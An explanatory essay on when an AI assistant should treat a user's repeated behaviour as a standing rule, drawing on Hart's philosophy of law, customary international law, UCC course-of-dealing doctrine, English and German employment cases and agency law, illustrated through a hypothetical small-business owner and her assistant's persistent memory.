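# When Repeated User Behavior Should Become a Binding Norm for an AI Assistant

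## What does it mean for a user's habit to bind an assistant?

An AI assistant is a program that runs on a large language model, a system that generates text from the text it receives. It answers questions, drafts documents and acts on a user's behalf once it is connected to their email or bank account. People who use one every day rarely spell out everything they want. They correct its drafts, click "approve" or let something pass, and over the weeks these actions form patterns. Users have to keep making the same corrections if the assistant ignores these patterns, but an assistant that turns every pattern into a rule may start doing things nobody asked for.

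People faced this problem before computers existed. Two firms might trade for years on terms that neither wrote down, or a landlord might accept the rent a week late every month, until one side insists on the agreement as written. Judges have had to decide how much weight to give the earlier conduct, and philosophers of law have asked what distinguishes a habit from a rule.

Suppose Dana runs a small business and has an assistant handle her correspondence and bills. Over a few months, she has shortened every email draft before sending it, approved every supplier payment under $200 without comment, and several times let the assistant message one client without the usual requirement to get her approval first. Should the assistant now write shorter emails, pay small bills on its own, and stop checking with her before it writes to that client? Most people would probably say yes to the first and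 hesitate over the other two, although her behavior is about equally regular in all three cases.

### Requests, habits, preferences and rules

"Make this one shorter" is a single request that covers only the draft in front of Dana. A habit is a pattern in what she does. She has cut every draft so far and will probably cut the next. An inferred preference is a belief about what she wants, based on what she does rather than what she says. That belief can be wrong even when the habit has no exceptions. For example, Dana may have nothing against long emails and may be cutting these drafts because they are padded.

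A standing rule, such as "keep Dana's emails under 100 words", is a norm that the assistant treats as binding on later occasions until the user changes it. If there is no standing rule, request or inferred preference, the assistant uses its default behavior.

An inferred preference and a standing rule lead to different behavior when there is a reason to act against them. Suppose a client asks Dana for a full account of a delayed order. An assistant that merely believes Dana likes short emails can weigh that belief against the client's request and write four paragraphs, while one with a 100-word rule has to keep to the limit or ask Dana for an exception. People want rules because they settle such cases in advance, but this is also why a mistaken rule does damage.

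A standing rule binds an assistant in a weaker sense than a contract binds its parties. It constrains what the assistant does later, much as a manager's instruction constrains her staff. Dana can revoke it just by saying so, for any reason or none, whereas a party to a contract ordinarily cannot drop a term alone. Courts also don't enforce such a rule.

### How conduct reaches a later session

Within one session, the model's input includes the conversation so far, so if Dana shortens two drafts in the chat window, the model has both edits when it writes the third. When she closes the session, that conversation drops out of the input, and the assistant starts the next session without anything it picked up about her. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey covering 435 works, calls assistants like this episodic, meaning that they take a task, act and reset.

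Persistent memory changes this by carrying information from one session into later ones through notes or records. For Dana's editing to affect an email next month, some process has to record it, and the system has to find that record when she asks for an email and include it in the text that the model receives. If any of these steps fails, her editing has no effect.

The steps also change the information they pass on. Suppose the software condenses a month of Dana's edits into the note "User prefers short emails". The note omits the number of drafts, the people she was writing to, and that she never stated this preference. A model that receives the note in June can't distinguish it from one Dana dictated.

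Ding and colleagues worry about this sort of drift. A stored preference, they write, can silently fix the default arguments of a tool call, which are the values an assistant fills in when it operates another program, such as the account on a payment form. A summary from months ago can override fresh evidence because the search for relevant records ranks it higher. They propose examining each stored item along six axes:

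- authority: what entitles the item to affect what the assistant does;
- scope: the people, tasks, tools and period to which it applies;
- mutability: whether anyone can revise it, replace it, let it lapse or lock it;
- provenance: where and when it originated, and what processing produced it;
- recoverability: whether anyone can undo it and the decisions that followed from it;
- actionability: whether it is evidence, a preference, a policy, a skill or a commitment that the assistant will carry out.

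The last axis matters most for Dana. Her forty silent approvals are evidence, but a memory system can turn them into a policy, "Pay supplier bills under $200," while tidying its notes, without Dana or anyone else deciding that it should. This part of the problem is also less studied, since research in the survey's corpus concentrates more on accumulating and retrieving stored information than on governing it.

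### Why regularity alone does not make a rule

A memory system could preserve every detail of a pattern without establishing whether the pattern is a rule. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gives the classic treatment of that question in *Sovereign and Subject*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), where he argues against an older theory that law rests on a population's habit of obeying a sovereign. He imagines a king, Rex, whose subjects have obeyed him for years. Rex dies, and his son, Rex II, issues a first order. Nobody has had time to form a habit of obeying Rex II, so under the older theory his order is not yet law. In an ordinary monarchy, however, it is law at once, because people already accept a rule of succession that refers to heirs in general. Hart concludes that habits "cannot confer rights or authority on anyone".

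Dana's payments have the same structure. Suppose the forty approvals were all for payments to five suppliers, and a sixth now sends a bill for $150. The habit involves only the first five, but a rule that the assistant may pay any supplier's bill under $200 would cover the sixth from the first day. Anyone who infers that rule from the approvals is extending them to a class of future cases that the approvals themselves do not include.

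Hart identifies three features that distinguish a social rule from a group habit. He compares a group that goes to the cinema on Saturday nights with a group whose men bare their heads in church. In both, most people do the same thing most of the time. But a person who skips the cinema need not face any criticism, while others treat a man who keeps his hat on in church as being at fault. Members of the second group also regard the deviation as a good reason for criticism, and the offender usually agrees. Finally, at least some of them see the behavior as a standard for everyone in the group. Hart calls this the internal aspect of rules and illustrates it with chess. An observer could record that players all move the queen in the same way, but the players also have views about how anyone ought to move it.

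People show this attitude when they criticize others and themselves, demand conformity, and use words like "ought" and "must". Hart holds that feeling bound is neither necessary nor sufficient for it. He also doesn't specify how many people must treat a pattern as a standard, or for how long. He thinks this is no more definite than how many hairs a man may have and still be bald, so a designer can't use his account to decide whether ten approvals make a rule.

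A designer can apply the test by looking at how Dana responds when the assistant sends her a long draft. If she replies "I keep telling you, short emails", she is treating the length as a fault. If she trims the draft and sends it, she may only be acting out of habit, like the cinema-goers. Waluchow, in *Lessons from Hart*, stresses that the function of a statement about a rule depends on who makes it. A historian who reports that a society has a rule is describing how its members behave and what attitudes they hold, while a member who invokes the rule is using it to judge conduct. An assistant that works from a log of Dana's clicks is in the historian's position, but the log shows her behavior and little of her attitude.

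Hart's distinction may not fit this case, because he wrote about groups and Dana is one person. However, Adams (2021), in *Practice and Theory in The Concept of Law*, notes that the philosopher Joseph Raz read Hart's account as covering personal rules too. For one person, the relevant criticism is largely self-criticism. Adams gives the example of a vegetarian who sometimes lapses late at night and remains a vegetarian so long as she sees the lapses as breaches. Similarly, Dana may have let the unconfirmed messages go because she was busy, while still thinking that the assistant ought to check with her first. The log would look the same if she had abandoned the rule.

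The philosopher Geoffrey Warnock raises another doubt, which Adams illustrates with pedestrians. People step back from the curb when a truck passes, and they would criticize someone who didn't, but no rule requires it. They just have a good reason to step back each time. Adams answers that responses to reasons vary with the circumstances, since how far people step back depends on the size and speed of the truck, whereas a "WALK" sign gives everyone the same instruction. Dana's edits could be checked for this difference. If she cuts every draft to about the same length whatever the subject, that looks like a rule. If she removes padding and keeps the detail a client needs, she is exercising judgment, and a word limit would not capture it well. This is only a clue, because someone with a fresh reason each time might still end up at 100 words.

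According to Waluchow, Hart later conceded to his critic Ronald Dworkin that his account covers only conventional rules, which people follow partly because the practice is shared. This limit matters little here, because a rule that an assistant draws from months of dealings with Dana has no basis other than the practice.

International lawyers make a similar distinction. Under the UN General Assembly's *Identification of customary international law* (2018), an unwritten rule binds states only if there is a general practice and states accept that practice as law. This acceptance distinguishes it from "mere usage or habit". The International Law Commission's *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law, with commentaries* (2018) gives the example of governments regularly rolling out red carpets for visiting heads of state without believing that they are legally obliged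 to.

The International Law Commission also says that silence can count as acceptance only if the silent state knew of the practice, had the time and ability to respond, and was in circumstances that called for a response. Dana's silence over the small payments meets only part of this test. She knew of each payment because she approved it, but she did not know that the assistant might be counting her approvals toward a rule, and she had no occasion to object to a rule that nobody had proposed.

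### Why turn to law

Hart and the law of custom both require acceptance as well as practice, but neither gives a quick way to detect acceptance in someone who has said nothing. Litigants regularly disagree about what their past conduct meant, so courts have had to find ways to detect it. Contract law in particular has tests for when repeated dealings count as agreed terms.

*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) makes the general case for borrowing such tools. It describes three ways law could inform the design of AI systems. Designers can have a system comply with the content of legal rules, adapt methods of legal interpretation to guide its reasoning when its instructions don't cover a situation, or use legal institutions as a blueprint. The paper's example of the third is agency law, which governs people who act for others and sometimes requires an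 agent to ask the principal (the person for whom the agent acts) for clarification. Dana's case calls for the second and third approaches. None of this requires treating the assistant as a legal person or supposing that it has a contract with Dana.

The proposal is a research agenda, and its main argument carries over only in part. Kolt and colleagues rest the appeal of law chiefly on its public legitimacy, because in a democracy accountable institutions make the legal rules. That is a good reason for an assistant to obey the law on fraud, but a much weaker reason to read Dana's editing habits the way a commercial court would read a course of trade, since no legislature considered emails like hers. Their other point, that legal rules are detailed because people have fought over them in real disputes, does carry over. If a doctrine has lasted through a century of arguments over what silence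 meant, courts have probably already encountered most of the ways to misread silence.

Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, takes the analogy further by comparing AI models to judges. Both extend patterns from past cases to new ones, and both face the question of "how much should the past bind the present". He adopts an old definition of precedent as either an example or a rule for later cases, and Dana's approvals could be read either way. The assistant would check whether the new bill resembles the old ones if it treated the approvals as examples, but would simply pay the bill if it treated them as a rule.

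The comparison is weakest where there is the least evidence. A judge who decides a case gives reasons, which later judges use to work out which other cases the decision applies to, but Dana gives no reasons when she clicks. On the other hand, a court usually has to interpret conduct after the parties have fallen out, when neither can be relied on to say what they meant at the time. The assistant has to interpret Dana's conduct before it pays the bill, when it can still ask her.

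## When does contract law treat repeated dealings as agreed terms?

Section 1-303 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model statute that the states enact with small variations, sets American commercial law's test for when repeated conduct counts toward an agreement. New York's text appears in the New York State Senate's *Course of Performance, Course of Dealing, and Usage of Trade* (2014). Course of performance is what the parties do under their present contract, course of dealing is what they did under earlier ones, and usage of trade is what people in their line of business generally do.

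### The elements of section 1-303

Suppose a mill contracts to deliver flour to a bakery every Monday for a year. The contract doesn't give a time of day, and the mill always delivers in the afternoon. In the fifth month the bakery's owner demands delivery at dawn, and the mill answers that they agreed to afternoon delivery. To show a course of performance, the mill has to establish four things.

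The contract has to involve repeated occasions for performance, such as weekly deliveries. The owner must have known how the mill was performing, so her silence doesn't count if she was away and thought the flour came at dawn. She must also have had an opportunity to object. Finally, she must have accepted the deliveries or acquiesced in them by not objecting. If she complained every Monday but took the flour because she had bread to bake, the mill could not claim that she had acquiesced.

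The drafters counted such conduct because they thought that the parties know best what they meant, and that their actions under an agreement are the best indication of it. They gave this reason in the official comments on the rule's former section, 2-208, reproduced in the Hawaii State Legislature's *Comments to Official Text*. Under comment 4, a single occasion of conduct is not a course of performance, although other sections of the Code can attach consequences to a single silence, such as a buyer's failure to specify a defect in the goods. Farnsworth (1984), in *Unification of Sales Law*, cites a Montana court that took the same view of course of dealing when it found that a bank had not engaged in a "sequence" of conduct by holding and paying one check. The minimum is therefore two occasions, and neither the statute nor the comments give a higher number.

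Course of dealing concerns earlier transactions. If the mill and the bakery had signed a similar contract every year for a decade, a court could use those dealings to interpret the new contract, provided they are "fairly to be regarded as establishing a common basis of understanding". The definition doesn't mention knowledge or an opportunity to object, and Farnsworth remarks that a party could not help being aware of its own past dealings. But both parties have to share the understanding, so the mill's private view of those dealings doesn't count.

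A usage of trade is a practice so regular in a place or an occupation that people are justified in expecting it. It can bind people who have never heard of it if they work in the trade or should have known about it. Farnsworth's examples include an 1832 English case in which a "thousand" rabbits meant 1,200, and an American case in which "minimum 50% protein" included 49.5 percent. Because such meanings can surprise the other side, a party who wants to prove a usage in court must notify them beforehand.

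Conduct and custom can explain a contract's words, add terms, or qualify existing ones. When they seem to conflict with the contract or with each other, a court first looks for a reasonable reading that makes them consistent. If there is none, express terms take priority, followed by course of performance, course of dealing, and usage of trade, in that order. If the contract had said "Monday before 6 a.m.", five months of afternoon deliveries could not change what those words mean. The mill could only use the deliveries to argue that the owner had waived the term, that is, given up her right to insist on it.

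How much the ranking protects an express term depends on how readily a court finds a conflict with it. Farnsworth compares two decisions that he says applied the same test of consistency inconsistently. In New York, a service station operator had a franchise that either side could end with 90 days' notice once the franchise period ran out. The court refused to hear his evidence of a custom of renewing such franchises unless the operator had materially broken the contract, because the evidence contradicted the termination clause. In the second case, a buyer had agreed to take at least 31,000 tons of phosphate a year, and then the price collapsed. A federal appeals court let the buyer show that people in the fertilizer trade treated such quantities as mere projections. It reasoned that this custom was consistent with the contract, which did not mention adjustments in a falling market.

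An instruction to an assistant can be read in the same two ways. Suppose Dana once typed "ask me before you pay anyone". A strict reader would say that her forty silent approvals don't affect what that sentence means, while a lenient one might decide that "anyone" never included the electricity company.

### How many repetitions have been enough?

English courts have mostly dealt with a narrower problem, in which a business repeatedly uses a form with a printed condition and then makes a new deal without the form. The courts must decide whether the condition still applies.

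In *Hollier v Rambler Motors (A.M.C.) Ltd* (1971), the Court of Appeal held that three or four repairs or services in five years were too few to make a garage's usual disclaimer part of a new contract. Hollier had arranged a repair by telephone, and a fire at the garage, where the wiring was faulty, damaged his car. The garage relied on a form that its repair customers normally signed, which disclaimed responsibility for damage by fire. Hollier had signed the form at least twice, the second time less than two months before the call, but had never read it. Lord Justice Salmon knew of no case in which anyone had even argued that so few transactions over so long a period could supply a term. He added that the clause would not have protected the garage even if it had been part of the contract, because an ordinary car owner would not have understood it to excuse the garage's own negligence.

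Salmon contrasted Hollier's visits with *Henry Kendall v Lillico*, a House of Lords case about defective animal feed. The buyer had placed three or four orders a month for three years, always orally. After each order the seller sent a written confirmation, called a sold note, with a condition that made the buyer responsible for hidden defects. The buyer received well over 100 of these notes and never read the condition. The Lords held that the condition applied, because a seller who had heard no protest in all that time had good reason to assume that the buyer agreed. The buyer did know there were conditions on the back of the note, according to the passage of the judgment in the CAUL OER Collective's *Terms implied as a result of previous dealings*.

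The House of Lords case *McCutcheon v David MacBrayne Ltd* (1964) involved more dealings than *Hollier*, but they were irregular. McCutcheon, a farm manager on the Scottish island of Islay, asked his brother-in-law to send his car to the mainland by ferry. The ferry sank because the crew navigated negligently, and the car was lost. The ferry company usually required customers to sign a "risk note" that excluded its liability, but this time the purser forgot to ask for one. McCutcheon had signed a risk note for each of four earlier shipments, three of them for his employer. His brother-in-law had shipped goods several times and had signed a note only on some of them.

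The company lost. Lord Reid said that conditions from a series of similar contracts might carry over into the next one if both parties would honestly have had to answer "Of course not" when asked whether they meant to leave them out this time. The brother-in-law would not have had to answer that way, because the company had not asked him to sign every time. Lord Hodson thought that even signing every time before would not have been enough, because the company departed from its routine on the day. Lord Devlin went furthest, saying that ninety-nine contracts on the same form would not affect a hundredth made without it unless they proved that the customer actually knew the term and agreed to it.

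Lord Devlin's requirement of actual knowledge did not last. Salmon took *Kendall* to mean that Devlin was wrong and that actual knowledge is only one fact among many. The approach that Lord Reid quoted survived, under which a judge decides "what each was reasonably entitled to conclude from the attitude of the other". An unread condition can therefore bind someone if the other side had no reason to suspect that it was unread.

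An American court accepted far fewer repetitions. Nanakuli, a paving company in Hawaii, bought its asphalt from Shell. When Shell raised its price in 1970 and again in 1971, it gave Nanakuli "price protection", meaning it kept charging the old price for work Nanakuli had already committed to. According to LSD.Law's *Nanakuli Paving & Rock Co. v. Shell Oil Co. Case Brief*, those were the only increases before 1974, when the price went from $44 to $76 and Shell refused to give price protection. Casebriefs' *Nanakuli Paving & Rock Co. v. Shell Oil Co* recounts that a jury found for Nanakuli and the trial judge set the verdict aside, but the Court of Appeals reversed his decision. According to the case note published by the Hawaii State Legislature, the court held that a jury could reasonably have found that the two occasions were unambiguous, and that they showed how Shell understood the contract,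 not that it was waiving a term.

The Nanakuli case is a weaker precedent for "twice is enough" than it first appears. The appeals court decided only that the jury's view was reasonable. Nanakuli relied on evidence of a usage in Hawaii's paving trade as well as the two occasions. There had been no third price increase, so Shell had given price protection every time the question came up.

### When an employer's practice becomes an obligation

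Employment cases are closer to Dana's in one respect. They concern something generous that an employer does repeatedly without promising to continue, and that employees come to count on, rather than a printed condition that one side forgot to attach.

The leading English authority is the Court of Appeal's *Park Cakes Ltd v Shumba & Ors* (2013). Four managers at a cake factory lost their jobs in 2009 and claimed double the statutory redundancy pay, arguing that their employer had always paid it. A union official testified that there had been at least seven rounds of redundancies and everyone had received the higher amount each time. Nobody contradicted this evidence, but the first tribunal said it could not infer that the employer had paid without exception. The Court of Appeal upheld an order for a new hearing, without deciding whether the managers were entitled to the money.

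Lord Justice Underhill asked whether the employer's conduct, in all the circumstances, had conveyed to the employees "an intention that they should enjoy that benefit as of right". Whatever the employer privately intended is irrelevant unless the employees knew of it or should have known. He listed six circumstances that will typically matter, which the Employment Appeal Tribunal's *Thomas & Ors v FW Farnsworth Ltd* (2021) quotes in full:

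- how many times, and over how long a period, the employer has paid the benefit;
- whether the benefit is always the same;
- how widely the employer has publicized it;
- how the employer describes it, for example as an "entitlement" or as "ex gratia" (a favor);
- whether it is consistent with the express terms of the contract;
- whether the practice is equivocal, meaning that discretion would explain it as well as obligation does.

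The employee has to prove the case, so an equivocal practice is not enough. The claimants in *Thomas*, former pizza factory workers, lost for this reason. They could prove only two rounds of enhanced payments, in 1997 and 1999, but the tribunal's reasoning did not depend on the number. The tribunal said that consistent payment would suggest a legal duty only to someone who cynically assumed that employers never pay more than they must. Some employers pay more because they think generosity makes workers productive, or because they want a good reputation.

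Underhill also reviewed two earlier cases that had different outcomes despite similar numbers of redundancy rounds. In *Quinn v Calder*, an employer had paid enhanced terms in all four rounds over seven years, and the judges held, after some disagreement, that the practice did not bind it. Higher management had made a separate decision each time. In *Albion Automotive v Walker*, six rounds in ten years were enough to bind the employer.

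German courts apply a doctrine called *betriebliche Übung*, or "works practice". Germany's Federal Labour Court (Bundesarbeitsgericht) defines it in *10 AZR 116/22* (2023) as the regular repetition of conduct from which employees may conclude that the employer means to grant them a benefit permanently. The court treats the conduct as an offer, which the employees normally accept by saying nothing. As in England, the test is how the employees were entitled to understand the conduct, not whether the employer wanted to bind itself.

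The Bundesarbeitsgericht applies a rule of three to yearly bonuses that an employer pays to the whole workforce without reservation, though special circumstances can override it. In *Sonderzahlung* (2011), the judges said they had set no binding number for benefits in general. People often summarize the doctrine as "three times and it's binding", which *Wahrheit und Mythos Betriebliche Uebung* (Grambow, 2015) lists among the myths.

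German and English law differ on whether calling a payment voluntary prevents it from becoming an obligation. In the 2023 German case, an employer had paid a Christmas bonus every year since 2003 and had marked it "freiw." (voluntary) on the payslips that reached the court. It stopped paying after the employee fell ill, and the Bundesarbeitsgericht awarded him €2,850 for three missed years. The court held that "voluntary" means only that no statute or collective agreement requires the payment, and does not settle whether it will be paid the next year. Underhill, by contrast, found it hard to see how employees could think a payment was contractual if the employer clearly and consistently called it ex gratia. The courts also treat changes in the amount differently. Underhill thought any inconsistency while the practice was forming would probably defeat the claim, but in Germany it may mean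 only that the employee is entitled to some bonus and the employer must set a fair amount each year.

A German employer can still protect itself by stating clearly that even repeated payments create no claim to future ones. The Bundesarbeitsgericht accepts such statements in principle, but in 2011 it struck down a contract clause that called all extra benefits both "voluntary" and "revocable at any time". The clause was unclear because "voluntary" implies that the employee never acquires a right to the benefit, while "revocable" implies that he has a right the employer can withdraw. By then the employer had paid an extra month's salary every year for more than twenty years.

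The counts in these cases do not line up with the outcomes:

| Case | Occasions | Did the practice bind? |
|---|---|---|
| *Kendall v Lillico* | Over 100 notes in three years | Yes |
| *McCutcheon* | Four signed notes, plus his brother-in-law's irregular ones | No |
| *Hollier* | Three or four repairs in five years | No |
| *Nanakuli* | Two price increases out of two | A jury could find so |
| *Quinn* | Four redundancy rounds out of four in seven years | No |
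| *Albion* | Six rounds in ten years | Yes |
| *Park Cakes* | At least seven rounds from 1993 to 2006 | Sent back for rehearing |
| *Thomas* | Two proven rounds | No |
| German yearly bonus | Three unreserved payments to the whole workforce | Normally yes |

A designer cannot derive a threshold from this table. Shell's two concessions supported a verdict against it, while following a practice four times out of four did not bind the employer in *Quinn*. The judges treated the count as one piece of evidence about what the other side could reasonably believe, and a low count was enough only when other evidence supported the same conclusion. The number of opportunities also matters. Shell made a concession at both of the price increases that occurred, whereas three or four repairs in five years gave Hollier and the garage little shared routine.

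### Do people want their flexibility enforced?

These doctrines assume that people's behavior while they are getting along shows what they agreed to. The legal scholar Lisa Bernstein disputes this. Traders who want to keep a relationship going make allowances for each other, such as accepting a late delivery or splitting an unexpected cost. In her view, they don't necessarily want a court to enforce those allowances after the relationship has broken down. They may have written the contract's strict terms for that situation. If a court reads the allowances into the contract, traders can no longer leave some terms to goodwill while relying on courts to enforce the rest.

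If she is right, enforcement also changes how people behave beforehand, because a supplier who knows that two favors can become a duty has a reason to refuse the first one. *Nanakuli* is an uncomfortable example, since Shell would have been safer in 1974 if it had been less accommodating in 1970. *More in Defense of U.C.C. Methodology* describes a prominent complaint against the Code, that relying on course of performance makes parties more rigid in their dealings.

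The best-known reply is Kraus and Walt's *In Defense of the Incorporation Strategy* (1999), which Gillette (2004) calls the most thorough rebuttal. The "incorporation strategy" is the practice of having courts use conduct and custom to interpret contracts and fill their gaps. Its defenders usually argue that writing down everything the parties take for granted is expensive, and that a court saves them most of that expense by consulting their conduct. The court will sometimes misread the conduct, but the defenders think such mistakes cost less than the drafting would. Another defense is that custom is part of the language in which the parties made their agreement, so a judge who ignored the rabbit dealers' usage would have misread the word "thousand". This second argument is weaker for course of performance, because what people do after signing a contract is not obviously part of the language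 they signed it in.

In *Custom in the Courts*, Bernstein (2015) tested the cost argument against the trade usage cases decided under the Code from 1970 to 2007 and concluded that the argument's empirical assumptions are highly questionable. That is a serious problem for anyone who wants to bind traders to industry custom. It bears less directly on repeated dealings between two parties, where the evidence is their own conduct rather than the practice of a whole trade.

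The Code also partly addresses the complaint about rigidity. When it is hard to tell whether an act shows what a term means or waives it, the official comments published by the Hawaii State Legislature give preference to waiver wherever that is needed to keep commercial contracts flexible and avoid surprise. A party who has waived a right can often reinstate it for the future, so treating a favor as a waiver does less lasting harm than treating it as proof of what the contract meant all along.

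The cost argument for incorporation applies only partly to an assistant. Dana will never write down everything she wants from her emails, so learning from her edits saves her work. But the defense of incorporation assumes that the alternative is to specify everything in advance. An assistant can propose one rule when it becomes relevant, and Dana can answer in a word. Because asking takes so little effort, the risk of misreading her is harder to justify. Bernstein's objection applies almost unchanged to Dana's tolerance. If every unconfirmed message she lets pass counts toward a rule, she has to object to each one, even those she was happy to overlook, to keep her protection. She is better off than Shell because she can cancel the rule at any time, but only after she discovers it exists.

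### Dana's three patterns under the elements

Dana's emails meet three of the four requirements for a course of performance. The assistant has drafted repeatedly, she knew how long each draft was, and she could object. The fourth requirement, acceptance, is missing because she objected by cutting every draft. Her edits show that she hasn't agreed to long emails, but they don't amount to an agreement on a 100-word limit, which nobody has proposed to her.

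Course of dealing suits the emails better. Each email is a finished transaction, and together they help interpret the next request, so "write to the client about the delay" has come to mean "write briefly". Anything Dana said about a particular email would override this reading, because express terms rank first. The missing acceptance could also come later, if the assistant starts sending shorter drafts and Dana stops cutting them. She would then be accepting a new practice that she knows about and could easily correct.

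Dana saw and approved all forty bills, and in doing so accepted a routine in which the assistant asks and she decides. The assistant has never paid a bill without asking, and a course of performance cannot be based on something that has never happened. Although the payments seem to satisfy every element, her approvals are better evidence for keeping the approval step than for dropping it. *Quinn* is the closest case, because there too someone decided on each payment separately. Underhill thought those separate decisions should count only if the employees knew or should have known about them. That condition is clearly met here, because the assistant requested each decision.

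Two details of the software could further weaken Dana's approvals. A button labeled "Approve this payment" would limit her consent to one bill, much as a careful German employer limits a bonus to one year. The assistant may also have a log showing that Dana clicked within a second and never opened the bill. That would make it less entitled to conclude that she considered the payment and agreed, whereas the seller in *Kendall* had no way of telling that the buyer hadn't read the notes.

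The assistant did repeatedly message one client without asking, but it is less certain that Dana knew the extent of this. She let some messages go, but she may not realize how many there were. Grambow describes an employer who tolerated paid smoking breaks totaling 60 to 80 minutes. His employees acquired no right to them, partly because he did not know how extensive they were. The pattern is also inconsistent. If the assistant sometimes asked before writing to this client and sometimes didn't, Dana, like McCutcheon's brother-in-law, could not have said what the routine was.

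Even if Dana fully knew about a consistent pattern, an express term would rank above it. If she told the assistant to check with her before writing to clients, that instruction is an express term, and the unconfirmed messages could displace it only as a waiver. If the requirement is instead a default the developer built in, contract law protects it less. According to the Code commentary that Farnsworth quotes, general rules of law apply only where the parties have no common understanding of their own.

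## Does a user's habit bind the user, the assistant or both?

The parties to a contract each look after their own interests, as the mill and the bakery do, but Dana's assistant is supposed to look after Dana's interests. The law of agency may fit her case better because it covers people who act for someone else. In a contract dispute, a court decides what one party owes the other, while in an agency dispute it often has to decide what the agent was entitled to do in the principal's name.

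The Restatement (Third) of Agency summarizes American agency law, and courts often rely on it even though it is not a statute. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), an agency relationship exists when a principal shows that she wants someone to act on her behalf and under her control, and that person agrees. The agent then owes her a duty of loyalty in everything connected with the job.

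### What an agent may do without being told

Under section 2.01 of the Restatement, an agent has actual authority if, when he acts, he reasonably believes that the principal wants him to act that way. His belief has to fit her "manifestations", meaning what she has said or done, so a wish she kept to herself gives him no authority.

Section 2.02, which Open Casebook's *Agency* (2025) quotes in full, sets the scope of that authority. An agent may do what the principal's words and conduct designate or imply, along with anything "necessary or incidental" to the principal's objectives. Express authority covers what the principal directed the agent to do, and implied authority covers what the agent needs to do to carry it out. An agent whose job is to drive a package across the country may buy gasoline on the principal's behalf. But an agent buying rare gaming books for a collector may not sign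 a purchase contract that also sends the collector's old bullying claims against the seller to arbitration. The casebook takes this example from a real dispute, in which the court held that a tax and estate planning attorney had no authority to sign an arbitration agreement in a hospital admission form.

An agent who knows what the principal means by an instruction must follow that meaning. Otherwise, he must read the instruction as a reasonable person in his position would, given the context and his duty to the principal. Dana's edits are evidence of what she means when she asks for an email, much as they were under course of dealing.

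### When silence becomes authority

Section 43 of the first Restatement, quoted in the Arkansas Supreme Court's *Central Surety & Insurance Corporation v. O. & S. Wholesale Company, Inc* (1937), provides that a principal who acquiesces in a series of acts by an agent indicates that the agent may do similar things in future. Accepting a single unauthorized act has a narrower effect. DeMott explains in *Ratification* that a principal who ratifies an act is bound as if the agent had had authority when he did it. If Dana lets one unconfirmed message stand, she may be accepting that message, but it takes a series to suggest that the assistant may send more.

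*Kansas Educational Ass'n, Etc. v. McMahan* calls acquiescence over a period of time perhaps the "most satisfactory indirect proof of actual authority". But a few instances may not be enough. In *Brientnall v. Peters* (1934), a lender admitted that a man named Hetrick had "in some cases" collected repayments on her other mortgage loans and that she had accepted the money. The Pennsylvania Supreme Court held that this was too little to establish his authority.

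The English Court of Appeal went further in *Hely-Hutchinson v Brayhead Ltd* (1967). Richards, Brayhead's chairman, acted as its managing director although the board had never appointed one. Several times he committed the company to a deal and told the board afterwards. In May 1965 he signed two letters on Brayhead's behalf to support Perdio, a struggling electronics company that Brayhead was taking over. One promised to cover any loss that Perdio's chairman, Hely-Hutchinson, suffered on a guarantee he had given to Perdio's bankers, and the other guaranteed repayment of his own loans to Perdio. Perdio failed, and Hely-Hutchinson claimed about £95,000 from Brayhead, which argued that Richards had no authority to sign.

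The judges held that Richards did have authority, according to extracts from their judgments published by TaxTMI (1967). Lord Denning agreed that a chairman cannot normally sign such letters without the board's approval, but found that Richards had authority "implied from the conduct of the parties and the circumstances". Lord Pearson relied partly on the fact that Richards sometimes reported large transactions to the board without seeking approval before or after, and the board accepted this. He added that the letters, though "large and hazardous", fell within the scope of Brayhead's business.

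A case note in the *Sydney Law Review*, *Directors' Authority and the Rule in Turquand's Case*, argues that the court misunderstood actual authority. The trial judge had found only that Richards had apparent authority, meaning he looked authorized to outsiders. In an earlier case with similar facts, *Freeman & Lockyer v Buckhurst Park Properties*, Lord Justice Diplock had said that individual board members' silent acquiescence would not confer actual authority. They would have had to communicate their consent to one another and to the director, by words or conduct. *Hely-Hutchinson* is still influential, however, and the Federal Court of Australia followed it in *Cambridge Gulf Holdings NL v CLC Corporation*, a case about an executive chairman.

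On Diplock's view, Dana's silence about the unconfirmed messages does not give the assistant permission to send more. On the Court of Appeal's view, her silence might give permission, but only if she knew about the messages, as Brayhead's board knew about Richards's deals when he reported them.

Another reason to be careful with these cases is that the people who argued that the agent had authority were outsiders who had already dealt with him, and the judges had to decide who would bear a loss. Before the assistant sends a message, there is no loss to assign, so it has less reason to assume it has authority when in doubt.

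### The principal can change course

In the employment cases, an employer's practice could become an obligation because it gave the employees a benefit of their own. An agent's authority is different, because he holds it for the principal's purposes and ordinarily has no right to keep it. Under section 3.10, a principal can revoke it even if she agreed not to, and the revocation takes effect once the agent has notice. There is a narrow exception for a power given as security, such as one that protects a lender's claim. The holder of such a power has a stake of his own, which Dana's assistant lacks.

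Under section 3.09, an agent's authority also ends, even if the principal says nothing, when circumstances change so much that the agent should conclude the principal would no longer agree. DeMott (2015), who led the drafting of the third Restatement, writes in *Defining agency and its scope* that an agent has to interpret instructions in light of the principal's "present wishes". If Dana's business runs short of cash in July, the approvals she gave in spring are weak evidence of what she would approve now.

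The obligations therefore fall mostly on the assistant. Dana's conduct can expand what the assistant may do. It can also affect what the assistant must do, because section 8.09 requires an agent to follow lawful instructions and her edits help show what her instructions mean. But Dana has no duty to the assistant to be consistent, and it cannot object that it relied on the pattern. In contract law, by contrast, a party may be unable to retract a waiver once the other side has relied on it.

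### Outsiders who rely on the pattern

Dana's habits may still bind her to other people. Under section 2.03, someone has apparent authority to act for a principal when an outsider reasonably believes they have that authority and the belief is traceable to something the principal said or did. Open Casebook's *Apparent Authority* (2024) contrasts this with actual authority, which depends on the agent's own reasonable belief.

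In *Freeman & Lockyer*, a property company's board knew that a director named Kapoor was acting as managing director, although nobody had appointed him to that role. Kapoor hired a firm of architects, and the company then refused to pay their fees. The Court of Appeal held that Kapoor had no actual authority to hire them, but that the company still had to pay because its board had allowed him to appear authorized.

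Suppose Dana's assistant orders packaging from the same printer every month, and she pays each invoice. In September she tells it to stop. Nobody tells the printer, and in October the assistant orders again because an old note remains in its persistent memory. Under section 3.11, the end of actual authority does not by itself end apparent authority, which lasts as long as the outsider can reasonably believe the agent still has actual authority. The printer would have a good argument that Dana owes it for the October order. She would have to notify the printer as well as correct the assistant to protect herself.

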